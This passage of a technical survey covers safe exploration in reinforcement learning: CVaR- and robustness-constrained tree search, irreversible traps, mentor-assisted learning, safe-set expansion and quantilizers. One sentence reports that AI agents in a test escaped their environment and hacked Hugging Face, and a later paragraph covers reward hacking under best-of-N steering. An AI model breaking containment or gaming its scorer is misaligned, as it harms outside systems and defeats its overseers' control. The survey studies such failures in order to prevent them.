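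Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, keep average reward as the objective and limit the CVaR of a separate cost. Leaving out the exploration bonuses, their search picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\big(\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}(s,a)-B\big),$$

where B is the remaining budget. The penalty λ rises when the estimated CVaR exceeds the budget and falls when it doesn't. If a fall costs 1, the worst tenth of outcomes costs 0.5 on the bridge, 0.1 on the ramp and nothing on the detour. With B = 0.2, the search prefers the bridge while λ is below about 0.05, then the ramp, and above about 0.31 the detour, though the ramp is within budget.

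The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the true CVaR exceeds the limit by at most a small margin once every node inside the tree has enough visits. For CVaR over the worst tenth of outcomes, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 148,000 visits per node. The theorem also assumes that the estimated CVaR already meets the limit, which the search does not ensure.

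A second version adds to the estimate a safety margin that shrinks as visits accumulate. In a highway simulator, it reduced the CVaR of the cost to 0.236, from 0.695 with ordinary MCTS, and doubled the reward. It is unclear whether it met the limit, which Zhang and colleagues set at 0.2 per step, or 4 over 20 steps. If the reported figures are averages per step, even the best one exceeds the limit, and if they are totals, ordinary MCTS meets it too.

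### Planning with a wrong simulator

All these risk measures use the simulator's probabilities. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning*, Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2025) instead value each action by its average reward under the worst model within a chosen distance of the simulator. Suppose this distance lets the search move 10 percentage points of probability to worse outcomes. The bridge then has a 15% risk and a value of 0.85, and the ramp has an 11% risk and a value of 0.84. The detour has no bad outcome to make more likely, so it keeps its value of 0.90 and the search chooses it.

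This result depends on which models are in the set. If the worst model can also include a fall on the detour, the detour's value drops to 0.81 and the bridge has the higher value again. But a set whose models only reweight known outcomes can't protect the robot from a danger missing from the simulator.

Dam and colleagues tested the method on Frozen Lake, a grid with holes where moves sometimes slip. When they planned for a 30% chance of slipping and the real chance was 50%, the best robust version reached the goal in 20% of runs, compared with 7% for the ordinary search. But when the real chance was also 30%, the robust versions still did better, reaching the goal in up to 35% of runs, compared with 10%. A robust plan can't beat the best ordinary plan when the model is exact (discounting aside), so the ordinary search must have been far from optimal. Some of the improvement may therefore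 come from better search rather than protection against a wrong model.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | Choice in the example | Guarantee | Simulations needed | Model it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic advice | Detour | No bad state within the steps checked, if the agent can enforce this | Any number | A complete list of possible outcomes |
| Shielded POMCP | Detour | Probability zero of a bad state | Enough particles to cover every possible state | A complete list of possible outcomes |
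| ConstrainedZero, target 2% | Ramp | No proven limit on failures | Not applicable | The simulator used in training |
| Entropic risk, β = 5 | Detour | The estimate converges to the lowest entropic risk | Error shrinks like 1/√n, with a constant that grows with β | The simulator |
| CVaR limit of 0.2 | Ramp, for moderate λ | Tail cost close to the limit, if the estimate meets it | About 148,000 visits per node in the example | The simulator |
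| Robust search | Detour or bridge, depending on the set | The estimate converges to the worst-case average | Error shrinks like 1/√n, with an unknown constant | Every model in the set |

The difference between listing outcomes and sampling them matters most when there are few simulations. The probability that 20 simulated crossings of the bridge include no fall is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. When that happens, the bridge's estimated entropic risk is 0 and its estimated CVaR is perfect, for any β and any fraction of worst outcomes. The robust search has no observed fall to make more likely, unless its set of models allows falls that were not sampled. Symbolic advice still rejects the bridge, because the solver checks only whether a fall is possible.

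## Why unrestricted exploration cannot be made safe

The planners in the last section could send a simulated robot over the bridge as often as they liked. An agent without a simulator has to learn what an action does by taking it, and it can't undo every action. This leads to a short argument:

1. An agent that must become optimal in every environment it considers possible has to keep trying everything.
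2. In some environments, one of the things it can try is fatal.
3. In such an environment, the agent will sooner or later destroy itself, unless it first loses the power to do so.

### Two buttons

Suppose a robot must press one of two buttons at each step. In one world the left button destroys it, and in the other the right button does. The harmless button earns 1 per press, while a fatal press and everything after it earn 0. The robot can't tell which world it is in before its first press. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses an example of this kind, and *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls a similar one the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

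Let p be the probability that the robot presses the left button first. A robot that knew which world it was in would earn T over T steps. If the first press is fatal, the robot loses all of this. If it survives, it knows which button is harmless and need not lose anything more. Its regret is therefore

$$\text{at least } pT \text{ if left is fatal},\qquad \text{at least } (1-p)T \text{ if right is fatal}.$$

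The table gives the lowest possible regret over 1,000 steps. The last row applies if the robot may also choose not to press, which earns 0.

| Policy | Left is fatal | Right is fatal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Left first with probability 0.9 | 900 | 100 | 500 |
| Fair coin | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Never press | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Randomizing moves regret from one world to the other but doesn't reduce the average. The regrets in the two worlds add up to at least T, so the regret in one of them is at least T/2. This holds for any policy, including one that depends on its history, because the history before the first press is the same in both worlds.

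Regret is sublinear if the loss per step shrinks to zero, which is the usual standard. Here the loss per step in one of the worlds never falls below ½, so no algorithm has sublinear regret in both. Kosoy defines a trap by this effect, as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to time once the agent enters it.

Giving the robot a safe way to wait doesn't restore sublinear regret either. If waiting earned 0.6 per step, a robot that always waited would have a regret of 400 in either world. It would survive and do better than by tossing the coin, but its regret would still grow in proportion to T.

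### Why an optimal agent tries everything

Sublinear regret requires an agent to do almost as well as was possible from the start. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study a much weaker standard. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate,

$$V^{*}(h_t)-V^{\pi}(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{with probability }1 .$$

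Here h_t is the history up to step t, and V is the discounted future reward, scaled between 0 and 1. The agent only has to act as well as possible from its current situation. A robot that has pressed the fatal button meets this standard, because no policy could earn any reward after that.

Only a stochastic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all these environments. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed the first one in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, after an earlier proof ruled out deterministic policies. Randomness lets an agent explore with probability 1/t at step t, which shrinks to zero, and still never stop exploring. Such an agent would explore about 14 times in its first million steps. If one exploratory action in ten is fatal, it has a 76% chance of destroying itself in that time.

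The 2020 theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, called No Heaven. It assumes that the agent's value never approaches 1, so the agent can't secure nearly maximal rewards forever. If it could, it would have no reason to look for anything better.

Suppose the delivery robot keeps returning to the edge of the drop, where a certain maneuver sends it over with probability 1%, but tries the maneuver only seven times. Consider a second world that is identical except that the eighth attempt brings maximal rewards forever. Until the robot makes that attempt, it observes the same things in both worlds and behaves the same way, so it never makes the attempt in the second world either. In that world, the best achievable value at the edge is 1, and the robot's value stays below this by some fixed margin. This contradicts the assumption that the robot is asymptotically optimal in every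 world. The same reasoning rules out any other finite number of attempts.

Cohen and colleagues call this the Try Everything Lemma. The lemma covers every computable course of action, of any length, in every recognizable kind of situation that keeps recurring. Each attempt at the maneuver carries the same 1% risk, so the robot eventually falls with probability 1.

### What "incapacitated" means

According to the theorem, any event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event stays accessible if some recognizable kind of situation recurs forever and some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from any such situation, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε > 0. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible before it happens, Cohen and colleagues call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent that can't destroy itself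 has lost a great deal of power. They note that even a pen gives a patient in a mental hospital the capacity for self-destruction. They accept that the word "incapacitated" doesn't suit a chess program, which never had that capacity.

The definition of "incapacitated" is broader than the everyday meaning. A robot behind a permanent railing is incapacitated in this sense, though it can still make deliveries. So is a robot that keeps getting opportunities to fall, if the probability of falling each time shrinks to zero. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every safe agent is useless. But the event could also be an injury to a bystander, in which case a designer has to make sure that the opportunities for injury disappear before one happens.

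The theorem also does not establish when the destruction will happen, and it applies only to an agent that treats every computable environment as possible, including ones where the eighth attempt at a dangerous maneuver brings an enormous reward. A designer can avoid the conclusion in four main ways, each of which gives up one of the premises.

### Resetting after each episode

If a supervisor replaces the robot after every episode, no action is irreversible. With episodes of 100 steps, a robot that presses the wrong button loses at most 100 in total, because it has learned the right one by the start of the second episode. Its regret is sublinear, but with probability one half, one robot is destroyed.

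Some theorems about episodes reset the regret calculation at the start of each episode but not the agent's state. Kosoy points out that regret in each episode is then measured against the best policy from the state where earlier episodes left the agent, so an agent in a trap incurs no further regret. In sufficiently general environments, algorithms that meet this standard eventually enter every trap they encounter.

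A simulator is easy to reset, but it may leave out the danger that matters. Outside a simulator, a reset may be impossible, as with a patient after surgery. A reset must also undo everything the agent has done, including any effects outside the test environment, and test environments have failed to contain AI agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

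### Keeping a way back

Much of the theory assumes instead that the MDP is ergodic, which here means that some policy leads from any state to any other. (This differs from the earlier sense, which concerned averages over runs.) In an ergodic MDP, the agent can recover from any mistake. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much, and they turn the assumption into a requirement. Someone may recall the agent at a random time T, and it must then be able to get home:

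$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\beta}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big(\text{the agent gets home from } S_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\big)\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\nu .$$

Here β is the agent's belief about the transition probabilities P, S_T is its state when the recall comes, and π_r is a return policy. The agent must use the same return policy whatever P is. If the way back is on the left in one possible world and on the right in another, a way back certainly exists, but the agent doesn't know whether to go left or right.

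Averaging the possible worlds into one model can hide danger. Suppose a robot can return home only through a door that either always opens when pushed or never does, with equal probability. In the averaged model, each push has an independent 50% chance of opening the door, so 20 pushes would almost certainly succeed, but the robot's actual chance of being locked out is 50%.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check quickly. They tested it on a simulated Mars rover that could descend steep slopes but climb only gentle ones. Without the constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater after reducing the uncertainty (entropy) of its map by 3,214. When it had to keep a 98% probability of being able to return, the reduction was 7,680, and at 70% it was 35,975. The constraint therefore helped exploration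 in this test, which covered only one piece of terrain. The algorithm replans after every step, so small risks of getting stranded may add up.

The rover could measure slopes from a distance before descending them. The robot with the two buttons has no such information, and no first press gives it more than a 50% chance of survival in both worlds. (The next section covers agents that use such information to explore outward from a known safe set.)

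### Aiming lower

An agent can also give up the goal of finding the best policy in every environment. A Bayes-optimal agent assigns a prior probability to each possible environment and maximizes its average value over them, so it stops exploring when another attempt would lower that average. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or, with prior probability ½, gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that it will always give 0 is at least 99%. Another attempt would then lower the expected value to less than 0.46, so the agent never tries again, even if the rewards would have begun at step 1,000.

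One of the three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, and so gave up whatever he might have gained. A Bayes-optimal agent also gives up possible gains by leaving some actions untried, but how safe this makes it depends on its prior. If it considers the two button worlds equally likely, it presses a button whenever waiting earns less than 0.5 per step.

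Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can always abstain safely. At each step it sees a situation and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or acts, for a reward that is at most 1 but may be a huge loss. The agent is familiar with one situation in which acting is good, and the reward for acting changes by at most L per unit of distance from it. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is at distance T from the familiar one, where T is the number of steps, no algorithm has sublinear regret.

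Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains beyond a distance of ln T. Within that distance, the agent acts until the data show that acting is harmful in that area. This gives sublinear regret when the situations are independent draws from a fixed distribution. But the agent still learns from real losses, each of which can reach about 14L in a run of a million steps. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that their model contains no error, such as a trap, that is irreparable over every horizon.

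### Asking someone who knows

In the two-button example, an agent can avoid the problem by asking one question of someone who knows which button is harmless. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand over any action to an advisor and observe what the advisor does. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing an MDP with finitely many states and how the advisor behaves in it. The advisor must never enter a trap and must choose a long-run optimal action with at least some minimum probability.

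The agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If not, the action might lead into a trap, so the agent delegates to the advisor. The robot delegates its first press for this reason. If the advisor presses right, the robot rules out the world where right is fatal and presses right by itself from then on.

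Let H = 1/(1 − γ) be the effective planning horizon for a discount factor γ. Kosoy proves that

$$\text{regret}=O\big(H^{3/4}\big),\qquad \text{number of delegations}=O\big(H^{1/4}\big),$$

where the second bound holds with a probability that approaches 1 as H grows. If H is 10,000 times longer, the bound on the number of delegations is ten times higher, but the bound on the loss per step is ten times lower. The hidden constants grow with the number of hypotheses. Some risk remains, because the agent discards hypotheses that seem very unlikely and may discard the true one.

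An agent in the real world rarely meets the same situation twice, so it has to apply advice from one situation to similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, assume that copying what a mentor did in a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations. They prove that even under this assumption, if the agent asks for help at a share of steps that shrinks to zero, its probability of catastrophe can approach 1 although the mentor is perfectly safe.

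The construction divides the possible situations into many sections, and the safe action varies between them. Suppose there are 10,000 equally common sections and the wrong action carries an average 0.0025% risk of catastrophe. An agent that can ask 1,000 questions over a million steps can learn the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. If it guesses wrong half the time in the others, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

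The agent can be nearly as safe as the mentor over a long run if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent follows what it has learned in familiar situations and asks the mentor in unfamiliar ones. If n numbers describe each situation, the total extra probability of catastrophe over T steps, compared with the mentor, is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring logarithmic factors, and so tends to zero as T grows.

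In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to MDPs with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. Both the regret and the number of questions are of order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)},$$

again apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants, over a million steps this means asking at about 3% of steps for n = 1, but at 53% for n = 10. The regret is measured against the mentor, so a poor mentor makes the guarantee worth little, whereas Kosoy's agent can outperform its advisor. The method also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues call a major open problem.

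In all these methods, the mentor shows the agent what to do. A mentor could instead watch the agent and block dangerous actions, which would interfere less. But Cohen and colleagues warn that a mentor may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions because it is complex and unfamiliar, even though the mentor would never have carried it out. Asking what the mentor would do can therefore protect the agent from dangers that it would run into if it only asked for permission.

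## Exploring outward from what is known to be safe

An agent that has nobody to ask can still avoid a fatal first try if danger builds up gradually. Suppose a delivery robot on a hillside can measure the slope where it stands. If slopes change slowly from place to place, a gentle slope there means that the ground one step away is also safe, so the robot can move there and measure again. The two-button argument doesn't apply, because gradual change rules out a deadly spot right beside a harmless one.

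In all the methods in this section, the agent starts from a safe set, which contains the states or policies that it already knows to be safe. It keeps confidence bounds on an unknown measure of safety, acts only where the pessimistic bound is acceptable, and enlarges the set as it gathers data. Unlike a shield, these methods don't need a model of where the dangers are.

### One step outward

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016) introduced this approach for MDPs in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, with an algorithm called SafeMDP. They adapted it from SafeOpt, a 2015 method for tuning a machine's settings.

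Let g(s) be the safety of state s, for example how far its slope is below the steepest one the robot can climb, and let h be the lowest acceptable value. Assume that g is Lipschitz continuous, which means that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If l_t(s′) is the lower confidence bound at a state s′ in the safe set after t measurements, the algorithm certifies every state s with

$$l_t(s')-L\cdot\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h .$$

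Suppose the lower bound on g at a measured point is 1.0, the limit h is 0, and g changes by at most 2 per metre. At a distance of x metres, g is at least 1.0 − 2x, so every point within half a metre is safe. The robot moves out 0.4 metres and measures again. If the lower bound there is 0.6, it certifies another 0.3 metres. Near a danger, the bounds approach 0 and the steps become tiny. On a grid of 10-centimetre cells, the robot needs a lower bound of at least 0.2 to certify the next cell, so it may stop short of the boundary of the safe region.

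A machine can switch directly between any two safe settings, but a robot has to travel and could get stuck in a crater, like Moldovan and Abbeel's rover. SafeMDP therefore adds a state only if the robot can reach it in one step from the current set and return through certified states. The robot then goes to the state with the widest confidence interval among those where a good reading could enlarge the set.

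Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover in a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars, with a hill too steep to climb and a crater too steep to leave. In 525 iterations, the rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting an unsafe move. Without the return condition, it soon got stuck. With that condition but no slope limit, it eventually attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that explored at random. A rover that measured the most uncertain safe places, whether or not they could enlarge the safe set, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

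### Why the set stays safe

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, prove safety for a simpler version of the algorithm. The proof is an induction on the safe set:

1. The starting set contains only safe states, by assumption.
2. Suppose that the set contains only safe states after step t − 1. A new state s enters at step t only if some s′ already in the set satisfies the condition above.
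3. If the confidence bounds are right, then g(s′) ≥ l_t(s′). Because g changes by at most L per unit of distance,

$$g(s)\ \ge\ g(s')-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ l_t(s')-L\lVert s-s'\rVert\ \ge\ h .$$

4. The enlarged set therefore contains only safe states, and the robot moves only within it.

The bounds hold for all states and all steps at once with probability at least 1 − δ, so with that probability the robot never enters an unsafe state, however long it explores. But this probability accounts only for measurement noise. Both papers assume that the robot knows exactly where each move leads. If a gust could push it out of the set, step 4 would fail.

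SafeMDP computes its bounds with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Its computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues instead average the measurements within a radius λ, which takes constant time per measurement, but their error bound never falls below Lλ. With the settings of their grid test, the bound is about 0.14 after ten nearby measurements, about 0.10 after a hundred, and always above 0.08. Their theorem on rewards then allows a loss of more than 16, out of a possible 100 if the reward per step is at most 1.

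Murali and colleagues report that exploring Martian terrain took 0.79 seconds and caused no violations, while an older method based on Gaussian processes took 10.73 seconds and caused one. They also report 1,979 certified states, compared with 674 for the older method. However, the grid had only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of distinct cells.

### From safe places to safe policies

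An agent that doesn't know where its moves lead can still certify whole policies, though not individual states. Liu and colleagues assume that the agent knows one strictly safe policy, whose expected cost c₀ is below the budget d. Their algorithm estimates the transitions, rewards and costs from data, then raises each estimated cost by a margin that shrinks with the number of visits. Among the policies whose pessimistic cost fits the budget, it runs the one with the highest optimistic reward.

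At first the margins are so large that even the safe policy may fail this test. The agent repeats that policy until its pessimistic cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. By then, similar policies also fit the budget, and the agent can start to improve. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gives the zero violation of the expected-cost budget mentioned earlier, and the regret after K episodes is of order

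$$\frac{H^{3}}{d-c_0}\sqrt{|S|^{3}|A|\,K},$$

ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't grow with K. Here H is the number of steps per episode, and |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as many episodes only double this bound, so the loss per episode tends to zero.

A safe policy is much less useful if it barely meets the budget. Halving the gap d − c₀ doubles the regret bound. Once the gap is below 1, halving it also quadruples the bound on how many episodes the agent spends repeating the safe policy. This second bound is of order H⁴|S|³|A|/(d − c₀)². For 10 steps, 20 states, 4 actions and a gap of 1, the formula gives 320 million episodes, although the true number may be far smaller.

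Suppose instead that the agent knows a strictly safe policy exists and knows its cost, but doesn't know which policy it is. For this case, Liu and colleagues give a second algorithm whose regret grows at the same rate, but which exceeds the budget in early episodes. They prove that the total violation stays bounded however long the agent learns. In this total, episodes under the budget offset episodes over it. For example, ten episodes that each exceed the budget by 5, followed by fifty that each stay 1 below it, count as zero violation.

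*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) extends the safe set of policies to continuous states and actions. It adds a policy if it is close enough to a certified one to stay within the cost budget even when their costs differ by the largest possible amount, just as the robot certified points within half a metre. The paper also explains that an agent can't simply pursue reward within the safe set, because the best policy may lie outside it and the data needed to certify that policy may come from places with low rewards. ActSafe therefore spends its first episodes reducing uncertainty, and it may earn little reward during that time.

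### Three methods from 2026

Two newer methods, both from Andreas Krause's group at ETH Zurich, pursue reward and enlarge the safe set at the same time. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the cautious policy acts instead. For example, if the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, the program permits an action with an estimate of 2.5 and rejects one with 3.5.

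The agent plans in a learned simulator, where a run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned, so it learns to avoid a takeover whenever it can safely earn more. Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode and that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

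Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid searching for the worst plausible model, which is generally intractable. They draw M models at random from a Gaussian process and require the policy to meet a slightly reduced budget in all of them. If at least one model is close enough to reality, the policy is safe in reality too. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds if

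$$M\ \ge\ \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-n(B^{2}/2+\varphi)}\big)},$$

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the true dynamics can depart from the prior model, and φ grows as the required closeness becomes stricter. With n = 4, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, this means about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice. Their agent must also choose policies that visit sufficiently uncertain states, and it stops exploring when no safe policy does so.

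*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that observes neither rewards nor costs. People judge only which of two responses is more helpful or more harmless, and whether a single response is harmless enough. The algorithm maximizes helpfulness plus a small multiple of the logarithm of each safety margin. The logarithm falls without limit as a margin approaches zero, so this term pushes the policy away from the boundary. The algorithm also limits each update so that no margin shrinks by more than half.

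The algorithm has to run slightly altered copies of the policy to find out which way to move. Chen and colleagues' theorem covers these copies, whereas an ordinary guarantee for the main policy would not. "Safe" here means only that average harmlessness meets a threshold.

| Method | What the researchers proved | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wendl and colleagues | Expected cost within budget in every episode, if the model's error bounds are valid | Neural networks in simulators and on a real remote-controlled race car | Within budget throughout; on the car, about twice the reward of the cautious policy over five training runs |
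| Vignola and colleagues | Expected cost within budget in every episode, with Gaussian processes | Gaussian processes on two simulated tasks; neural networks in simulators and on a real race car | Within budget in both simulated tasks (five runs each) and on the car (three runs) |
| Chen and colleagues | Average harmlessness above the threshold for every policy run | A problem with six states; a language model with eight trainable parameters | No violations; an older method violated the threshold in 67% to 69% of iterations on the small problem and 43.5% on the language model |

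The theorems don't cover the race cars. The proofs need error bounds that contain the true dynamics, but the programs on the cars measure uncertainty by how much several neural networks disagree, and networks trained on the same data can agree and all be wrong. The car results are encouraging, but three or five training runs would probably miss a rare failure. The experiments do support taking uncertainty into account. When Vignola and colleagues applied the budget only to the average model, the agent exceeded it in both simulated tasks, and a similar shortcut led to higher costs on the car.

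In the language-model test, the safe method raised the helpfulness score from 2.39 to 2.74, while the older method reached 2.94. Chen and colleagues simulated the human judgments using scores from other models. With their batch sizes and 300 iterations, one run takes about 157 million judgments to adjust eight parameters, far more than people could realistically provide.

### When an assumption fails

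All these guarantees depend on how smooth the unknown function is. In the hillside example, suppose that g can fall by 4 per metre. A point half a metre from a reading of 1.0 may then have a value of −1, but the robot still certifies it because it assumes g falls by at most 2 per metre. Setting L to 20 would be safe, but a reading of 1.0 would then certify only points within 5 centimetres, and a robot on a grid of 10-centimetre cells would never move.

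Methods based on Gaussian processes usually need a limit on the RKHS norm, which measures how complex a function is. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) found that too low a limit easily leads to safety violations, while too high a limit can leave the algorithm "getting stuck". *PACSBO* (2024) instead estimates the norm from data, and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates it and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. But no finite set of readings can rule out a sharp drop between two of them, so any such proof must assume something about the function. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) proves that some such assumption is unavoidable. The safe set can grow only if data from inside it reduce the uncertainty outside it.

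Even with the right smoothness, the confidence bounds have to be wide enough, and in practice they often are not. According to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025), implementations of SafeOpt and its relatives had replaced the proved bounds with a constant, usually 2, and so lost their guarantees. SafeMDP's own Mars test did this. The interval extends √β standard deviations on each side of the estimate, and the theorem requires

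$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\ln^{3}(t/\delta),$$

where B here limits the squared norm of the safety function and γ_t measures how much t observations can reveal about it. At t = 525 and δ = 0.05, this gives more than 480 standard deviations even if γ_t is only 1. The test used β = 2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. A move whose lower bound just meets the limit then has about an 8% chance of being over it, even if the statistical model is correct. Turchetta and colleagues chose this value openly, to show that less cautious settings can work. They also set the slope limit at 25°, although the rover could climb 30°, so a small error did not have to cause a failure.

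If the starting set contains an unsafe state, the induction fails at its first step. Wendl and colleagues rely on the cautious policy throughout learning, so an error in that policy can do damage at any time. If a simulator overestimates the grip of a car's tyres, the cautious policy may brake too late when the program switches to it in a dangerous situation. Vignola and colleagues guard against this by requiring a starting policy that stays below the budget, with some room to spare, in every model that is plausible at the outset. The true system must still be among those models.

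Finally, the best places may be safe but out of reach. Suppose a ditch separates the hillside from a second plateau where deliveries earn far more. The robot can't certify a path through the ditch, so it never reaches the plateau. Yang and colleagues note that exploration is likely to stay in the connected region where it began, and that it may not cover all of that region because some uncertainty can remain at the edge.

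The theorems about reward account for this by using a weaker standard of comparison. Vignola and colleagues compare the agent only with policies it could reach through a continuous series of safe ones. A robot confined to a small plateau can therefore be "near-optimal" in this sense while earning little reward. Reducing the safety margin sometimes connects two plateaus, because a narrow ridge between them then passes the safety test. If it doesn't, someone has to certify a starting point on the second plateau and carry the robot there.

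## Staying close to a trusted policy

Random choice can also make an agent safer. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 essay, illustrates this with a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. Someone who picks at random will very probably get a good apple, but picking the one with the highest score on some test removes that protection, because the test may wrongly give the rotten apple the highest score.

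Each method below starts from a policy that people already trust and limits how far a new policy may depart from it. These methods mostly don't need the safety measurements that exploration from a safe set requires.

### Sampling from the best fraction

Jessica Taylor, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It uses a trusted policy π₀, such as the way human couriers choose routes, and a fraction q that the designer picks. The quantilizer ranks the actions by estimated reward and keeps the top ones that together make up a share q of the couriers' choices. It then draws one of these at random, in proportion to how often the couriers choose it. At q = 1 it imitates the couriers, and as q shrinks to zero it approaches an agent that always takes the route with the highest estimated reward among those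 any courier ever uses.

Each kept action has probability π₀(a)/q, except that one on the borderline may have less, and all other actions have probability zero. So π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q for every action. If c(a) ≥ 0 is the harm done by action a, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c]=\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \sum_a\frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a)=\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

The proof requires only that c is never negative, so the bound covers even harms that nobody has thought of.

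Suppose the couriers' choices lead to a disaster one time in a million. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer causes one at most one time in 10,000. It reaches this limit if every disastrous route is in the top 1%, perhaps because they are shortcuts. If a disastrous route ranks first, an agent that maximizes estimated reward takes it every time.

No other policy does better under the same bound. If a policy gives some action a probability above π₀(a)/q, a harm that comes only from that action breaks the bound. The best policy within the bound puts the maximum permitted probability on the top-ranked actions, which is what a quantilizer does. *When to use quantilization* adds that rewarding an agent for choosing common actions is no substitute, because the agent still tends to settle on one fixed action, which may carry all the hidden harm.

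The guarantee depends on c never being negative. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, considers actions that can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose half of the couriers' routes do a hidden harm of 100 and the other half do a hidden good of 100. The couriers do no net harm on average, but a quantilizer might keep only harmful routes. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only exact imitation has a guarantee.

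Carey also tested quantilizers on three games with faulty rewards. In one, a simulated robot earned reward for leaning forward, although the real aim was to hop forward without falling. Quantilizers achieved more of the real aim than reward-maximizing agents in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, where the theorem gives no guarantee. In pinball, where the theorem does give one, they did somewhat worse than imitation. One possible reason is that the programs only approximated a quantilizer, using neural networks trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations.

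A simpler program draws N actions from π₀ and takes the one with the highest score. It can only return an action it has drawn, so the action's probability is at most N·π₀(a), and N plays the role of 1/q. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with N = 75. Always taking the top score led to safety violations in 7.8% of runs in one setting and 9.5% in another. Choosing at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely, reduced these figures to 5.2% and 7.2%. The bound can't explain the improvement, because the original policy had violations in 10.3% of runs, and 75 times that is far above 100%. Choosing at random probably helped by making errors in the scores matter less.

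### Where the bound stops helping

A quantilizer that chooses separately at each step can multiply an action's probability by up to 1/q each time, so over T steps it can multiply the probability of a sequence of actions by up to (1/q)ᵀ. Suppose a disaster takes three particular steps in a row, and the couriers whose behavior serves as the trusted policy take each step 1% of the time. They cause the disaster once in a million trips. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that ranks each of these steps first causes it on every trip.

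If the program instead ranks complete three-step plans and quantilizes once, the probability is again at most 1 in 10,000. But it then has to find the top 1% of whole plans, which is harder when the plans are long. Quantilizing each step separately is safe enough if the harm from each step doesn't depend on the other steps, because the total harm is then still at most 1/q times the couriers' total.

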